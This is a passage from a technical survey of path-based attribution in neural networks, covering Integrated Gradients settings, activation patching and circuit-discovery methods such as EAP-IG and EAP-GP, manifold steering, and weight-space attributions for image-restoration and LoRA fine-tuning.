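They tested Integrated Gradients in eight settings, combining two baselines (a vector of zeros or a special token such as a mask), two numbers of steps (100 or 1,000) and two outputs (a probability or the score from which the classifier computes it). These choices could significantly affect the results. Among all the methods they compared, some of the most popular configurations did poorly even on simple shortcuts, while a method that others had dismissed as too simple worked remarkably well for BERT.

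The choice between raw score and probability as the output matters because the two rise at different points on the path. Suppose the raw score rises from 0 to 10. The probability then rises from 0.5 to almost 1, and about 91 per cent of that rise occurs before the raw score reaches 3. Attributions for the probability therefore depend mostly on the features that have an effect early on the path, whereas attributions for the raw score also give full weight to later changes. A benchmark result for Integrated Gradients applies only to the setting the researchers used.

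### Scrambling the weights

In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues proposed a simpler check that does not require a known answer. It replaces a network's learned weights with random ones and computes the map again. If the map barely changes, it cannot depend much on what the network learned. A second version of the check randomises the training labels.

This test can expose a method that only traces the edges of objects. The same objection partly applies to Integrated Gradients, because its scores contain the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ. With a black baseline, that factor is large for bright pixels regardless of the weights, so a bright object may remain visible on the map after the weights are scrambled.

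But a map can pass this test and still credit the wrong features, because the test checks only whether the map depends on the model, which is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. Suppose a method computes correct scores and then swaps them between two features. Scrambling the weights would change the swapped scores as much as the correct ones. A map that credits the irrelevant methyl group would probably pass too, since that credit comes from a particular circuit that scrambling would destroy.

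### A test for least-resistance paths

None of these studies tested Guided Integrated Gradients or Geodesic Integrated Gradients. The path methods they did test all use straight lines.

The molecule networks would make a useful first test, because their weights are public and a path that changes the methyl group separately avoids the error. A least-resistance path may not do this. All gradients are zero at the zero baseline, so the greedy rule of Guided Integrated Gradients cannot distinguish one atom from another there. The stated metric of Geodesic Integrated Gradients may not help either, because if the output rises steadily along the straight line, that line is already a shortest path and the error remains. The graph version, which penalises the whole gradient, might find a better path.

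Researchers could use the image network to test the claim that Geodesic Integrated Gradients is not sensitive to a black baseline, by comparing the method's scores for the black and grey baselines with the known answer.

A more decisive test would use trained classifiers with verified shortcuts. Each photograph would contain two small patches of similar size and contrast, one on the left and one on the right, and each patch would be either striped or dotted. Researchers would train three classifiers on the same photographs but with different labels:

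- For the first, the left patch determines the label.
- For the second, the right patch does.
- For the third, the label is positive only if both patches are striped.

The patterns would vary independently of each other and of everything else in the photograph. Both patches would always be present, so a missing patch could not serve as a cue.

Before computing any attributions, the researchers would check that each classifier relies on the intended features in every test image. The first classifier's answer should change when the pattern of the left patch changes, but not when the right patch or the rest of the photograph does. They would run corresponding checks for the other classifiers and discard any image that failed.

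The researchers would then explain the same images using the straight line, a path that follows the data (such as that of Manifold Integrated Gradients), and the two least-resistance methods. All would use the same baseline, endpoints and model output. A randomly displaced straight line, the control suggested for the masking tests, would be useful here too. The researchers would choose all settings using separate images.

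For the first two classifiers, the attribution should move from one patch to the other even though the photograph stays the same. A method that highlights any sharp pattern would fail this test. The third classifier tests whether Guided Integrated Gradients leaves out one of two necessary patches, as it left out x₂ in f = x₁ + x₁x₂. On images with two striped patches, a good map should assign attribution to both.

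The score should also account for the size of each attribution. Researchers could replace a patch with the baseline, measure the change in output, and compare it with the patch's total attribution. The two values should be close for the first two classifiers. For the third, completeness may prevent them from matching, so the fair measure is whether each necessary patch gets a substantial positive score. Some of the patches should be nearly black, because the claimed advantage of Geodesic Integrated Gradients is greatest for such patches.

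If the least-resistance methods beat both the straight line and the random detour on all three classifiers, that would be good evidence that their paths help identify what a model uses. An advantage only for dark patches would suggest that the baseline problem is the cause, and averaging over several baselines might solve that with less computation. At the search speed that Salek and Enguehard reported, explaining 100 images for each of five training runs per classifier would take about 345 hours, or two weeks on one graphics processor.

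A text version of the test could use a transformer trained on masked text, such as Steerling-8B from Madsen and colleagues, because a fully masked baseline resembles the model's training inputs. The points between the mask's vector and a word's vector would still be unlike those inputs, but because both endpoints would resemble them, differences between the maps would be easier to trace to the path.

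## Interventions inside the network

A network computes its output through a series of intermediate values, called activations, and software can overwrite any of them during the computation. A path can therefore run through activations as well as pixels or word vectors. Researchers can check the scores directly by changing an activation and measuring how the output changes.

### Replacing one component's value

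The standard check, activation patching, uses two inputs. In an example from Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, the clean input is "The keys on the cabinet", which calls for "are", and the corrupted input is "The key on the cabinet", which calls for "is". The researcher stores the activations from the corrupted run, then runs the clean input again with one component set to its stored value. If m is a measure of the output, such as the probability of "are" minus the probability of "is", the effect of component a is

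m(clean input, with a set to a′) − m(clean input)

where a′ is the component's value in the corrupted run. The component may be a single neuron, an attention head (a unit that moves information between words), or an MLP layer (a block that processes each word's vector separately).

Replacing a component's value with the value it takes on another input applies the causal definition of reliance to part of the network. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for such methods, point out that, unlike replacement with noise or constants, this gives the component only values that it takes for some input. The combination can still be unusual, because one component's value comes from one sentence and the rest from another. The choice of corrupted input also determines what the test measures. For the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", a corrupted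 input that replaces a name with a random one tests how the model prefers "Mary" to a random name, which is only part of completing the sentence.

Intervening on a network takes a lot of computation because every component needs its own run. GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model that is tiny by current standards, has 32,491 connections between its heads and MLP layers. Researchers looking for a circuit, a small part of the network that reproduces a given behaviour, have to test every connection.

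### Gradients as estimates of patching effects

Let F(a) be the output measure as a function of one component, with everything before it at its clean value and everything after it recomputed. For a small change, calculus gives

F(a′) − F(a) ≈ ∇F(a) · (a′ − a)

This one-gradient estimate is called attribution patching. Two forward passes give all the values of a and a′, and one backward pass all the gradients, so the amount of computation hardly depends on the number of components.

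The estimate fails when the component is saturated on the clean input. Suppose F(a) is the S-shaped function 1/(1 + e⁻ᵃ), and a is 6 on the clean input and −2 on the corrupted one. Patching lowers the output from 0.998 to 0.119, an effect of −0.88. But the curve is almost flat at 6, with a slope of 0.0025, so the estimate is 0.0025 × (−8) = −0.02. Averaging the slope over five points between the two values, at −0.4, 1.2, 2.8, 4.4 and 6, gives 0.097 and a much better estimate of −0.78.

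With enough points, the average would give the exact answer, because

F(a′) − F(a) = ∫₀¹ ∇F(a + t(a′ − a)) · (a′ − a) dt

This is completeness for a single component. Completeness holds on every path, so another path can improve on the straight line only by reducing numerical error. Using a separate path for each component would also take more computation than patching the component directly. Moving many components at once saves computation, but then the choice of path matters.

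For the product x₁x₂, where both components are 1 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted one, the one-gradient estimate for each component is −1, which is exactly the effect of patching that component alone. Averaging the gradient along a straight path that changes both components together gives each only −½. Averaging thus corrects for saturation but splits the credit between the components, as it does between input features.

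### How well the estimates match measured effects

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied the one-gradient estimate to connections. They found that it identified circuits better than ACDC, an automated search that uses activation patching directly. They called this surprising because the estimate only approximates what ACDC measures, and suggested using it to narrow the search before running ACDC.

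Hanna and colleagues replaced the single gradient with an average along a path and named the result edge attribution patching with integrated gradients, or EAP-IG. They blend the word vectors of the corrupted and clean inputs in m steps, so that the whole network moves from one state to the other. If zᵤ and z′ᵤ are the clean and corrupted outputs of component u, the score of its connection to component v is

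(z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · (1/m) Σₖ ∇ᵥL(k/m)

where L is the output measure with its sign reversed, ∇ᵥL is its gradient with respect to the input of v, and k/m is the clean input's share of the blend.

To test the scores, they built a circuit from the highest-scored connections and gave every other connection its value from the corrupted input. They call a circuit faithful if the model still behaves as it does on the clean input. On their scale, 1 means the circuit preserves the whole behaviour and 0 means the output is no better than on the corrupted input.

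With m = 5, EAP-IG matched or beat the one-gradient method on all six tasks tested with GPT-2 Small. The gap was at least 0.2 for naming a capital city's country. For subject–verb agreement, the one-gradient circuits preserved nothing until they had 1,000 connections, partly because they lacked the essential connection from the word vectors to the first MLP layer. But on the task with Mary and John, scored by the difference between the two names, circuits from either estimate levelled off at about 0.6, while circuits chosen by real patching quickly passed 0.8.

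EAP-IG agrees with measured effects less well than these results suggest. Its scores had a correlation above 0.8 with patching effects on every task, always higher than the one-gradient scores had. But its average error was not consistently smaller than theirs, and its ranking of all the connections was further from the patching ranking. Its ranking was closer only among the top 50 or so connections. Hanna and colleagues argue that these matter most, since most connections are nearly irrelevant. One possible reason for the poorer overall ranking is that a shared path can shrink an effect that the single gradient gets right, as in the product example.

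They also tested a simpler method that averages only the gradients at the two ends of the path. EAP-IG beat it only on subject–verb agreement. In the S-shaped example, the two-ended average gives −0.43, about half the true effect, so a method can select good circuits without estimating effects accurately. Most of the improvement over a single gradient seems to come from including the gradient at the corrupted end, and little from the exact path.

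### Components that people can name

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) used path estimates to find patterns rather than heads or layers. They trained sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, plus an error term. Many of these directions respond to something a person can name, such as plural nouns. This helps because users ask about patterns, while input attribution scores pixels.

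Their model, Pythia-70M, was small enough for a path estimate that takes more computation, with ten gradients for each layer in turn. Components now share a path only with others in the same layer. They compared the estimates with exact patching effects on 30 inputs. The single-gradient estimate was accurate for most components but underestimated effects in the first MLP layer and the early layers of the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output. The path estimate was much closer to the exact effects in those layers.

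For subject–verb agreement, fewer than 100 of these named features and error terms accounted for most of the model's performance, while about 1,500 neurons accounted for half. Removing a few of the features eliminated the model's ability to do the task. As its title indicates, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) disputes that circuits made of neurons have to be large.

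The most direct evidence about reliance comes from a classifier that Marks and colleagues trained to tell the biographies of nurses from those of professors. In the training data, gender predicted profession perfectly, so the classifier could learn to use either. They estimated which features had the largest effects, judged by eye which of those concerned gender, and switched them off. On new data in which gender and profession were independent, the classifier's accuracy for profession rose from 61.9 to 88.5 per cent, and its agreement with gender fell from 87.4 to 54.0 per cent, close to chance.

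This shows that the scores pointed to features the classifier used, and that people could recognise those features without knowing the cue's location in advance. It does not compare paths, however. A single gradient was accurate in most layers, so it might have led to the same features.

### A path chosen by the model's gradients

Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *EAP-GP*, let the model determine the path, as the least-resistance methods do, but for the opposite purpose. They object that the straight path wastes steps in places where the gradient is almost zero. Their path starts at the clean activation and repeatedly moves in the direction that brings the model's output closest to its output for the corrupted activation:

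γⱼ₊₁ = γⱼ − gⱼ / ‖gⱼ‖

Here gⱼ is the gradient of the squared difference between the two outputs. This is steepest descent, so the path follows large gradients instead of avoiding them.

The table shows the percentage of the model's behaviour that each method's circuits preserved when they kept about 2.5 per cent of the connections. GPT-2 XL has 1.5 billion parameters, 13 times as many as GPT-2 Small.

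| Task | Small, one gradient | Small, EAP-IG | Small, EAP-GP | XL, EAP-IG | XL, EAP-GP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John | 57 | 62 | 80 | 81 | 83 |
| Subject–verb agreement | 76 | 85 | 96 | 99 | 99 |
| Gender stereotypes | 90 | 91 | 91 | 100 | 100 |
| Capital to country | 61 | 92 | 94 | 89 | 92 |
| Word to category | 46 | 56 | 67 | 89 | 94 |
| Later year | 96 | 99 | 99 | 99 | 99 |

On the small model, the chosen path improved results by more than 10 points on three tasks and made little difference on the others. The headline gain of 17.7 points on the Mary and John task depends on the circuit's size. With 1.9 per cent of the connections instead of 2.5, both methods scored 65 per cent. The gains were mostly smaller on GPT-2 XL, but its circuits may have left less room for improvement because they were much larger. 2.4 per cent of its connections is about 54,000, compared with about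 800 for the small model. The paper's figures for the later-year task conflict. For the same size of circuit, EAP-GP scores 99.8 against the other method's 97.6 in the main comparison, but 98.98 against 99.45 in the appendix.

Each score is the average gradient on the curved path multiplied by the straight-line change in the activation. This is not a path integral along the curved path, so the scores need not sum to the change in output. The misprinted formula for Geodesic Integrated Gradients has the same mismatch. The definition also requires the path to end at the corrupted activation, but the update rule does not bring it there. Dividing by ‖gⱼ‖ makes every step exactly 1 unit long, so five steps cover at most 5 units, however far away the corrupted activation is.

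In the S-shaped example, the path would start at 6, step through 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, and stop well short of −2. The average slope at the five points after 6 is 0.074, which gives an estimate of −0.59. The straight path's estimate of −0.78 was closer to the true −0.88. The fixed step length could also explain why Zhang and colleagues sometimes got worse circuits with more than five steps. More points normally make an integral more accurate, but here they lengthen the path.

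EAP-GP still provides the best causal evidence so far that adapting a path to the model can help. When the rest of the network received corrupted values, EAP-GP's circuits worked better on several tasks than circuits found with the straight path. But this test covers whole sets of connections, and Zhang and colleagues did not compare the scores of individual connections with patching effects. They also did not compare EAP-GP with the average of the gradients at the two ends of the path, which had nearly matched EAP-IG.

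Using a path that favors steep regions selected better circuits than using a straight line, but took about five times as much computing time. This result is mildly discouraging for least-resistance paths, which avoid steep regions. It may not apply to images, because large gradients between two sentences that differ by one word may be more informative than large gradients between a photograph and a black image.

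### Results on larger models

Mueller and colleagues compared circuit-finding methods on models of up to 8 billion parameters, with tasks that include arithmetic and school science questions. They separate two goals that earlier tests had often mixed. Let f(k) be the share of the model's behaviour that a circuit with a fraction k of the connections preserves. Their two scores are

CPR = ∫₀¹ f(k) dk

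CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(k)| dk

CPR rises with a circuit's performance, while CMD measures how far that performance departs from the full model's in either direction. Some components work against the right answer, so a circuit that omits them can outperform the full model. If f(k) were 1.2 at every size, CPR would be 1.2, better than the full model's 1, but CMD would be 0.2 instead of the ideal 0. A low CMD is the better guide to what the model relies on, because components with negative effects are part of the explanation. Hanna and colleagues suspected this problem in their word-to-category task, where one version of EAP-IG produced circuits that preserved more of the behaviour than those chosen by real patching.

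The best methods for finding circuits were attribution and learning by optimisation which components to keep. But sparse autoencoder features were no better than plain neurons for finding where a model stores a particular variable. That tempers the results of Marks and colleagues, because a feature that is easy to name need not match a variable in the model's computation.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports on a competition based on the benchmark, in which combining several methods helped, as did removing components whose contributions were unstable. Researchers now also use EAP-IG as a routine tool. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) uses it to choose which part of a language model to modify when a stored fact needs correcting. This use assumes the scores are accurate and does not test them.

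### Three geometries for activation space

Circuit methods use a path to estimate the effect of its endpoint, while steering sets an activation to each point on the path in turn to show how the model behaves there. Most steering methods add a fixed vector to an activation, which moves it along a straight line.

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, treat this as a choice of metric. If h is an activation vector, the three metrics they compare are

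- Flat: G = I, for which the shortest paths are straight lines.
- Density: G = I / (α p(h) + β), where p(h) measures how common activations near h are, and α and β are positive constants. Steps through regions that the model rarely visits are long, so the shortest paths stay near natural activations.
- Pullback: G = JᵀJ + εI, where J contains the partial derivatives of the outputs with respect to h. A step is long if it changes the outputs a lot.

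The pullback metric JᵀJ extends the metric behind Geodesic Integrated Gradients, ∇f∇fᵀ, from a single output f to many outputs. These outputs are the square roots of the probabilities that the model gives to a set of possible answers, such as the seven weekdays.

In the main experiments, Llama 3.1 8B, a 2024 language model, answered questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" For each possible answer, Wurgaft and colleagues averaged the activations in one late layer over all questions with that answer, then drew a smooth curve through the averages. They drew a similar curve through the average output probabilities. Both curves were loops for weekdays and months, with neighbouring days or months side by side, and open lines for letters and ages.

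For the density metric, they followed the curve of natural activations. For the pullback metric, they chose a route along the curve of natural outputs and searched for activations that produce those outputs. Neither method solves for the shortest path directly. The table gives two results for each task. Output distance measures how far the steered outputs are from the curve of natural outputs, summed along the path, so lower is better. R² measures how closely a path follows the curve of natural activations, with 1 as a perfect match.

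| Task | Output distance, straight | Output distance, natural curve | R², straight | R², pullback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.93 | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.77 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.75 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 | 0.23 | 0.78 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 | 0.24 | 0.47 |

Along the natural curve, the model's answer moved from Monday to Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday in order. On the straight line, probability jumped between non-adjacent days, and sometimes words unrelated to the task became more likely than any single day. A circle illustrates why, because if the seven days were evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, the midpoint of the line from Monday to Thursday would be only 0.22 from the centre, where no day is much closer than any other.

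Part of this result follows from the method. The natural curve passes through the average activations for Tuesday and Wednesday, so the model unsurprisingly answers "Tuesday" and "Wednesday" there. The pullback test is more informative because its target came from the outputs. It moved the path substantially towards the natural curve on all four tasks, but the match was far from exact, especially for ages. The researchers also searched only 32 dimensions of the 64-dimensional space in which they had fitted the natural curve, which excluded most of the routes that could have produced the same outputs.

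Wurgaft and colleagues obtained similar results for words arranged on an invented grid that the model had to learn from its prompt. Moving along one direction of the grid barely changed the position in the other. In a small network that predicts video frames of a car in a valley, steering along the curve moved the car smoothly, while steering in a straight line produced blurred cars and sudden jumps. They also cite Sarfati and colleagues (2026) for evidence that linear steering can have uncontrolled effects on the shape of the output distribution, even when it gets the average right.

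### Learning the metric from outputs

To draw the natural curve, someone must label the activations and know the order of the answers. Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026), in *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, avoid both requirements by learning the metric. They train an encoder, a network that maps each activation to a short code, so that the distance between two codes matches the difference between the model's outputs for the two activations. The encoder's partial derivatives then replace J in the pullback metric. The user needs to supply only the list of possible answers.

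On the same four tasks, the learned paths reliably reached the intended answer and gave it a final probability 1.4 to 5.7 times that of the better of two baselines, linear steering and the labelled curve. By the output distance of Wurgaft and colleagues, the paths were 12 times as natural as the better baseline for weekdays and 2.4 times as natural for months, but less natural for letters and ages, which have more possible answers. Oozeer and colleagues used a few hundred facts per task, each in about 21 wordings. They claim only that a smooth approximation is useful for steering, not that activations form a true smooth surface.

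The metric is meant to assign zero distance to any step that leaves the outputs unchanged, apart from the small term εI that keeps it well defined. This is sensible for steering, since two activations that lead to the same behaviour are interchangeable, but it can make attributions misleading. In the product example with the detour through (10, 0), the path collected large scores of opposite sign while moving along a contour, which added no length. A steering experiment would not detect this problem, because it records only the outputs along the path and does not divide credit among coordinates.

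### Flat regions around natural activations

Zhang and colleagues plotted the gradient for one connection in the Mary and John task as they moved its activation in a straight line between its clean and corrupted values. The gradient was close to zero over the first and last fifths of the line, so almost all of the change in output occurred in between. One explanation is that each natural activation lies in a basin, a region where later layers correct small disturbances and produce nearly the same output. Ordinary saturation would give the same curve, though, and the result from one connection is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

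If basins are common, they affect every method in this section. A gradient taken inside a basin is a poor predictor of patching's effect, since patching moves the activation to another basin. A path integral still gives the right total if enough of its points fall on the boundary between basins. But if the boundary covers a tenth of the path, five evenly spaced points can all miss it and give an estimate of zero.

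The pullback metric hardly constrains a least-resistance path inside a basin, because a basin is a flat region. The metric mainly determines where the path crosses from one basin to the next, and with only one output it may not determine even that. Evidence for error correction would therefore support using long patches rather than small disturbances, but it would not show which path to use for dividing credit.

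### What carries over to explanations of inputs

The steering results support the worry that the straight line of Integrated Gradients passes through states that the model handles unnaturally. They also suggest a check for images that would take little compute, in which researchers record the probabilities of all labels at each point on a path instead of only the one they want to explain. If the model briefly favors "jellyfish" on the path from a black image to a photograph of a jet, the gradients at that stage are poor evidence about jets.

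Using many outputs could also improve the metric of Geodesic Integrated Gradients. A path that keeps the score for "jet" constant but changes the score for "bird" would no longer have zero length. The improvement would be limited because a classifier with 1,000 labels has at most 999 independent probabilities. At least 149,529 of the 150,528 directions in a 224 by 224 colour image would still have zero length before the term εI is added.

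A path that steers behaviour smoothly shows how the network represents a variable, but not which input features it used to compute that variable. Two models could arrange the weekdays in the same loop even if one used the number in "four days after Monday" and the other ignored it and always added four days. If every test question used "four", their outputs would match, and steering between Friday and Sunday would look the same in both. To tell them apart, a researcher would have to change "four" to "five" and check whether the answer changed, or patch the activations at that word and trace the effect to the output.

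## Paths through the network's weights

A network's output depends on its weights as well as its input, so a path can also run from one set of weights to another while the input stays fixed. Some researchers use such paths to find which weights matter for a task, by dividing a change in performance among the weights. Others look for a path between two trained networks along which the loss stays low, and ask whether such a path means that the two networks use the same features.

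### Dividing a change in loss among weights

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce its loss, a number that measures how far its outputs are from the right answers. Let θ̄ be the weights of a baseline network that cannot do a task, and θ the weights of a target network that can. Parameter-space integrated gradients gives weight i the score

Aᵢ = (θᵢ − θ̄ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ (∂L/∂θᵢ)(θ̄ + t(θ − θ̄)) dt

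This is Integrated Gradients with weights in place of pixels and the loss L in place of a label's score. Completeness still holds, so the scores sum to L(θ) − L(θ̄). A negative score means that, over the whole path, the change in that weight helped reduce the loss.

The matching intervention is to reset a weight to its value in the baseline network. As with inputs, the effect of the reset can differ from the score. For example, a network with one hidden unit and no ReLU multiplies its input x by a weight a and then by a weight b, so f = a·b·x. When x = 1, this is the earlier product of two variables, so if the weights (a, b) go from (0, 0) to (1, 1), each gets a score of ½, but resetting either one returns the output to 0.

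Weights also cause a problem that pixels do not, because many settings of the weights compute the same function. For example, (1, 1) and (2, ½) both give f = x. If the baseline is (1, ½), where f = x/2, moving to (1, 1) changes only b, so b gets all the credit, while moving to (2, ½) changes only a, so a gets it all. Both results are correct by the causal definition, since resetting the credited weight undoes the improvement, but two networks that compute the same function get different scores. Weight scores therefore show where one particular network stores an ability, and a retrained copy may store it elsewhere.

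### Scores along the training path

The straight line runs through networks that training may never have visited. Two earlier methods follow the route that training actually took. Friedemann Zenke and two colleagues introduced synaptic intelligence in 2017 to help networks learn new tasks without forgetting old ones. During training, it keeps a running total for each weight:

ωᵢ = −Σₛ gᵢ(s) · Δᵢ(s)

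Here gᵢ(s) is the derivative of the loss with respect to weight i at training step s, and Δᵢ(s) is the change in the weight at that step. The total estimates how much the changes in the weight reduced the loss. The method divides this total by the square of the weight's overall change plus a small constant, and uses the result to set the penalty for changing that weight during the next task.

These totals tend to be too high. The computer estimates each derivative from a small batch of examples, and plain gradient descent then moves the weight by −ηgᵢ, where η is the learning rate. Each step therefore adds ηgᵢ² to the total, which is never negative. Suppose the true derivative is 0 but the estimate is randomly 1 or −1. With η = 0.01, the total after 1,000 steps is 10, although the weight's movements did nothing to reduce the loss.

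Loss change allocation, which Janice Lan and colleagues introduced in 2019, removes this bias by computing the derivatives over the whole training set. This takes far more computation, but the scores, which can be positive or negative, add up at each step to almost exactly the true change in loss. Lan and colleagues found that barely more than half of the weights lowered the loss at any given step, and that some whole layers raised it over the course of training.

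This finding is relevant to the theory of least-resistance paths. Gradient descent on the whole training set, with very small steps, would follow a curve of steepest descent. On such a curve, no weight's contribution opposes the fall in loss, so no-cancellation completeness holds. Real training uses small batches and larger steps, and the contributions of almost half of the weights oppose the fall at any moment.

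As with inputs, the scores depend on the order of the changes. If training raises the two weights of f = a·b·x from 0 to 1 one at a time, the second weight to change gets all the credit, so two runs that end at the same weights can produce opposite scores.

### Filters that remove blur or noise

In *Finding Discriminative Filters for Specific Degradations in Blind Super-Resolution*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2021) applied the straight-line version to networks that enlarge and clean up low-quality photographs. These networks consist of many filters, small grids of weights that slide across an image. The researchers wanted to know which filters remove blur and which remove noise in a network that had learned to do both.

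The baseline network could enlarge a clean photograph but could not remove blur or noise. Fine-tuning it on blurred and noisy photographs produced the target network and kept the two networks close together. Because the baseline lacks the ability being studied but still produces a picture of the right scene, the scores should not reflect unrelated changes. A sum over 100 points approximated the integral.

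A filter might score highly because it helps with every kind of image. To find the filters specific to blur, Xie and colleagues averaged the absolute scores over blurred images and subtracted the average over noisy ones. Without this subtraction, the filters they found for blur were also needed for removing noise. A drawback of absolute scores is that a filter whose change raised the loss can rank as high as one whose change lowered it.

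They then reset the top 1 per cent of filters to their baseline values and measured how much the restored picture changed. The table shows the mean squared difference between the pictures' brightness gradients, in thousandths. The "input path" method varies the photograph instead of the weights and collects the gradients with respect to the filters along the way.

| How the filters were chosen | Blurred photographs | Noisy photographs |
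|---|---|---|
| Weight path | 6.68 | 6.62 |
| Input path | 4.31 | 4.22 |
| Largest change in weights | 0.18 | 0.49 |
| At random | 0.07 | 0.04 |

After Xie and colleagues reset the deblurring filters, the network left blurred photographs blurred but could still remove noise. Resetting the denoising filters had the opposite effect. This is good evidence that the network causally relies on these filters, because the experiment intervened directly on the trained network and included a random control. It does not show that a path was needed to find them, because the comparison left out the obvious alternative that takes less computation, multiplying each weight's change by a single gradient.

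### From removal to transplant

Resetting weights to their baseline values tests whether an ability needs them. To test whether they are sufficient, a researcher would copy them into the baseline network and check whether it gains the ability. Weights can be necessary without being sufficient. Suppose f = a·b·x, with (a, b) equal to (1, 1) in the target network and (0, 0) in the baseline. Resetting a in the target network makes the output 0, but copying only a into the baseline network leaves the output at 0.

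In a related experiment, Xie and colleagues started from the baseline network and retrained only the filters in the selected positions, 1 per cent of the total. The table gives the quality of the restored pictures as PSNR, in decibels. Higher is better, and a rise of 10 decibels means that the mean squared error falls to a tenth.

| Filters retrained | Blurred photographs | Noisy photographs |
|---|---|---|
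| All | 29.20 | 26.71 |
| Top 1% for deblurring | 28.05 | 25.59 |
| Top 1% for denoising | 27.46 | 25.79 |
| Random 1% | 27.03 | 25.53 |

Retraining the deblurring filters closed almost half of the gap between random filters and full retraining for blur, while retraining the denoising filters closed less than a quarter of the gap for noise. The filters' positions therefore matter, at least for blur. But retraining gave these filters new values, so the experiment does not show that the original values would work in another network. Filters chosen by the input path or by the largest change in weights did worse than random ones, and Xie and colleagues left the explanation to future work.

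Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) use the same scores in *Restoring without Forgetting* to teach a network a sequence of tasks. For each new task, they briefly train all the weights, use the scores to select 2 to 3 per cent of the filters, and return the rest of the network to its previous state. They then train only the selected filters. The network removed haze and snow about as well as one fine-tuned with LoRA, a common method that adds small trainable corrections throughout a network. It reached 29.73 decibels for haze and 27.94 for snow, against 29.69 and 27.97 with LoRA, which added about ten times as many parameters. Training a few filters can evidently give a network a new ability. Feng and colleagues did not train randomly placed filters for comparison, so it is unclear how much the scores contributed.

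They did use a random control when they reset filters to the baseline. Their baseline network simply reproduces its input. The table shows picture quality in decibels after they reset either the highest-scored filters or the same number of random ones:

| Filters reset | Haze, top | Haze, random | Snow, top | Snow, random | Low light, top | Low light, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.52 | 27.52 | 27.85 | 27.85 | 20.23 | 20.23 |
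| 0.1% | 23.15 | 26.95 | 26.34 | 27.75 | 19.29 | 20.76 |
| 0.5% | 19.40 | 23.72 | 21.20 | 27.23 | 17.13 | 21.83 |
| 1% | 16.10 | 18.79 | 20.19 | 23.73 | 13.16 | 18.01 |
| 1.5% | 15.85 | 18.11 | 20.42 | 20.67 | 11.62 | 16.89 |
| All selected | 15.48 | 18.74 | 19.00 | 20.72 | 8.72 | 15.47 |

With all the selected filters reset, picture quality was about the same as for the untreated photographs (15.55 for haze, 18.94 for snow and 9.72 for low light). The output for a hazy photograph was almost identical to the photograph itself, so the network had stopped removing haze without otherwise damaging the picture.

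Feng and colleagues take this as proof that the ability is located in a few filters. But the tested networks appear to come from their own method, which trains only the selected filters for each new task. If so, resetting all of them undoes all the training for that task, and the ability would have disappeared whichever filters the method had selected. The smaller resets are more informative. At 0.1 per cent, the top-scored filters matter much more than random ones for haze, but at 1.5 per cent the two are nearly equal for snow. Resetting a few random filters even improved the low-light pictures.

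The selected filters are not specific to one task either. When Feng and colleagues extended the sequence to ten tasks, 54 per cent of the filters selected for the fourth task had already served earlier tasks, as had 88 per cent of those selected for the tenth. They acknowledge that resetting the filters for one task can harm another. Unlike Xie and colleagues, they do not subtract the scores for other tasks, so their ranking may favour filters that are influential in general.

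### Allocating fine-tuning capacity

LoRA represents its correction to each weight matrix as the product of two thin matrices. Their shared inner dimension, the rank, determines how many numbers are trained. Ordinary LoRA gives every layer the same rank. *IGU-LoRA* (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses parameter-space integrated gradients to give some layers higher ranks than others. The baseline is a correction of zero, which leaves the original network unchanged. Cui, Li and colleagues start with an average rank of 32 and cut it to 16 during training by removing the parts with the lowest scores.

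They compared it with ordinary LoRA and with AdaLoRA, which also adjusts the ranks but scores each weight by its size times a single gradient. On five tests of reasoning and question answering with a small language model, Qwen-2.5-0.5B, their method averaged 59.2 per cent, against 57.7 for AdaLoRA and 56.6 for LoRA. On two of the tests, removing the path lowered their method's average from 58.3 to 57.8, while AdaLoRA averaged 56.8. The path therefore accounts for about a third of the gain over AdaLoRA on these two tests, and other changes, such as favouring weights with stable scores, account for the rest.

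Even that third may not come from a path integral. To save time, Cui and colleagues compute the gradient at only one random interior point for each batch of examples. Their printed estimate for a weight w is

(|w| / 2N) · |g(0) + 2g(t) + g(1)|

where g(t) is the derivative at point t and N is the number of intervals. The full sum has N − 1 interior points, so a single point standing in for all of them needs a weight of 2(N − 1) instead of 2. If the derivative is constant, the correct score is |w·g|, but the formula gives 2|w·g|/N, which is a tenth of that for their N of 20. Averaging over more batches doesn't correct this, so their theorem that the error shrinks with more batches and intervals cannot hold for the formula as printed.

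Multiplying every score by the same factor would not change the ranking. But the formula also gives the two ends of the path half of the total weight, when they should get 5 per cent. If the experiments used this formula, they tested something close to the average over the two ends, which nearly matched a path integral in the work on circuits.

Accuracy after fine-tuning is also only indirect evidence of what the network relies on. Cui and colleagues remove low-scored parts but then keep training, so the network can learn to compensate for losing parts it relied on.

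### Low-loss paths between trained networks

Networks trained on the same task from different random starting points end up with different weights. In 2018, Garipov and colleagues and, independently, Draxler and colleagues found that simple curves often join such networks without any rise in loss along the way. Researchers call this mode connectivity, and they call a rise in loss along a path a barrier. A common choice of curve is

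γ(t) = (1 − t)²θ₁ + 2t(1 − t)θ₁₂ + t²θ₂

where θ₁ and θ₂ are the weights of the two networks and θ₁₂ sets the bend. To find the bend, the computer adjusts θ₁₂ until networks at random points on the curve have a low loss on a chosen dataset.

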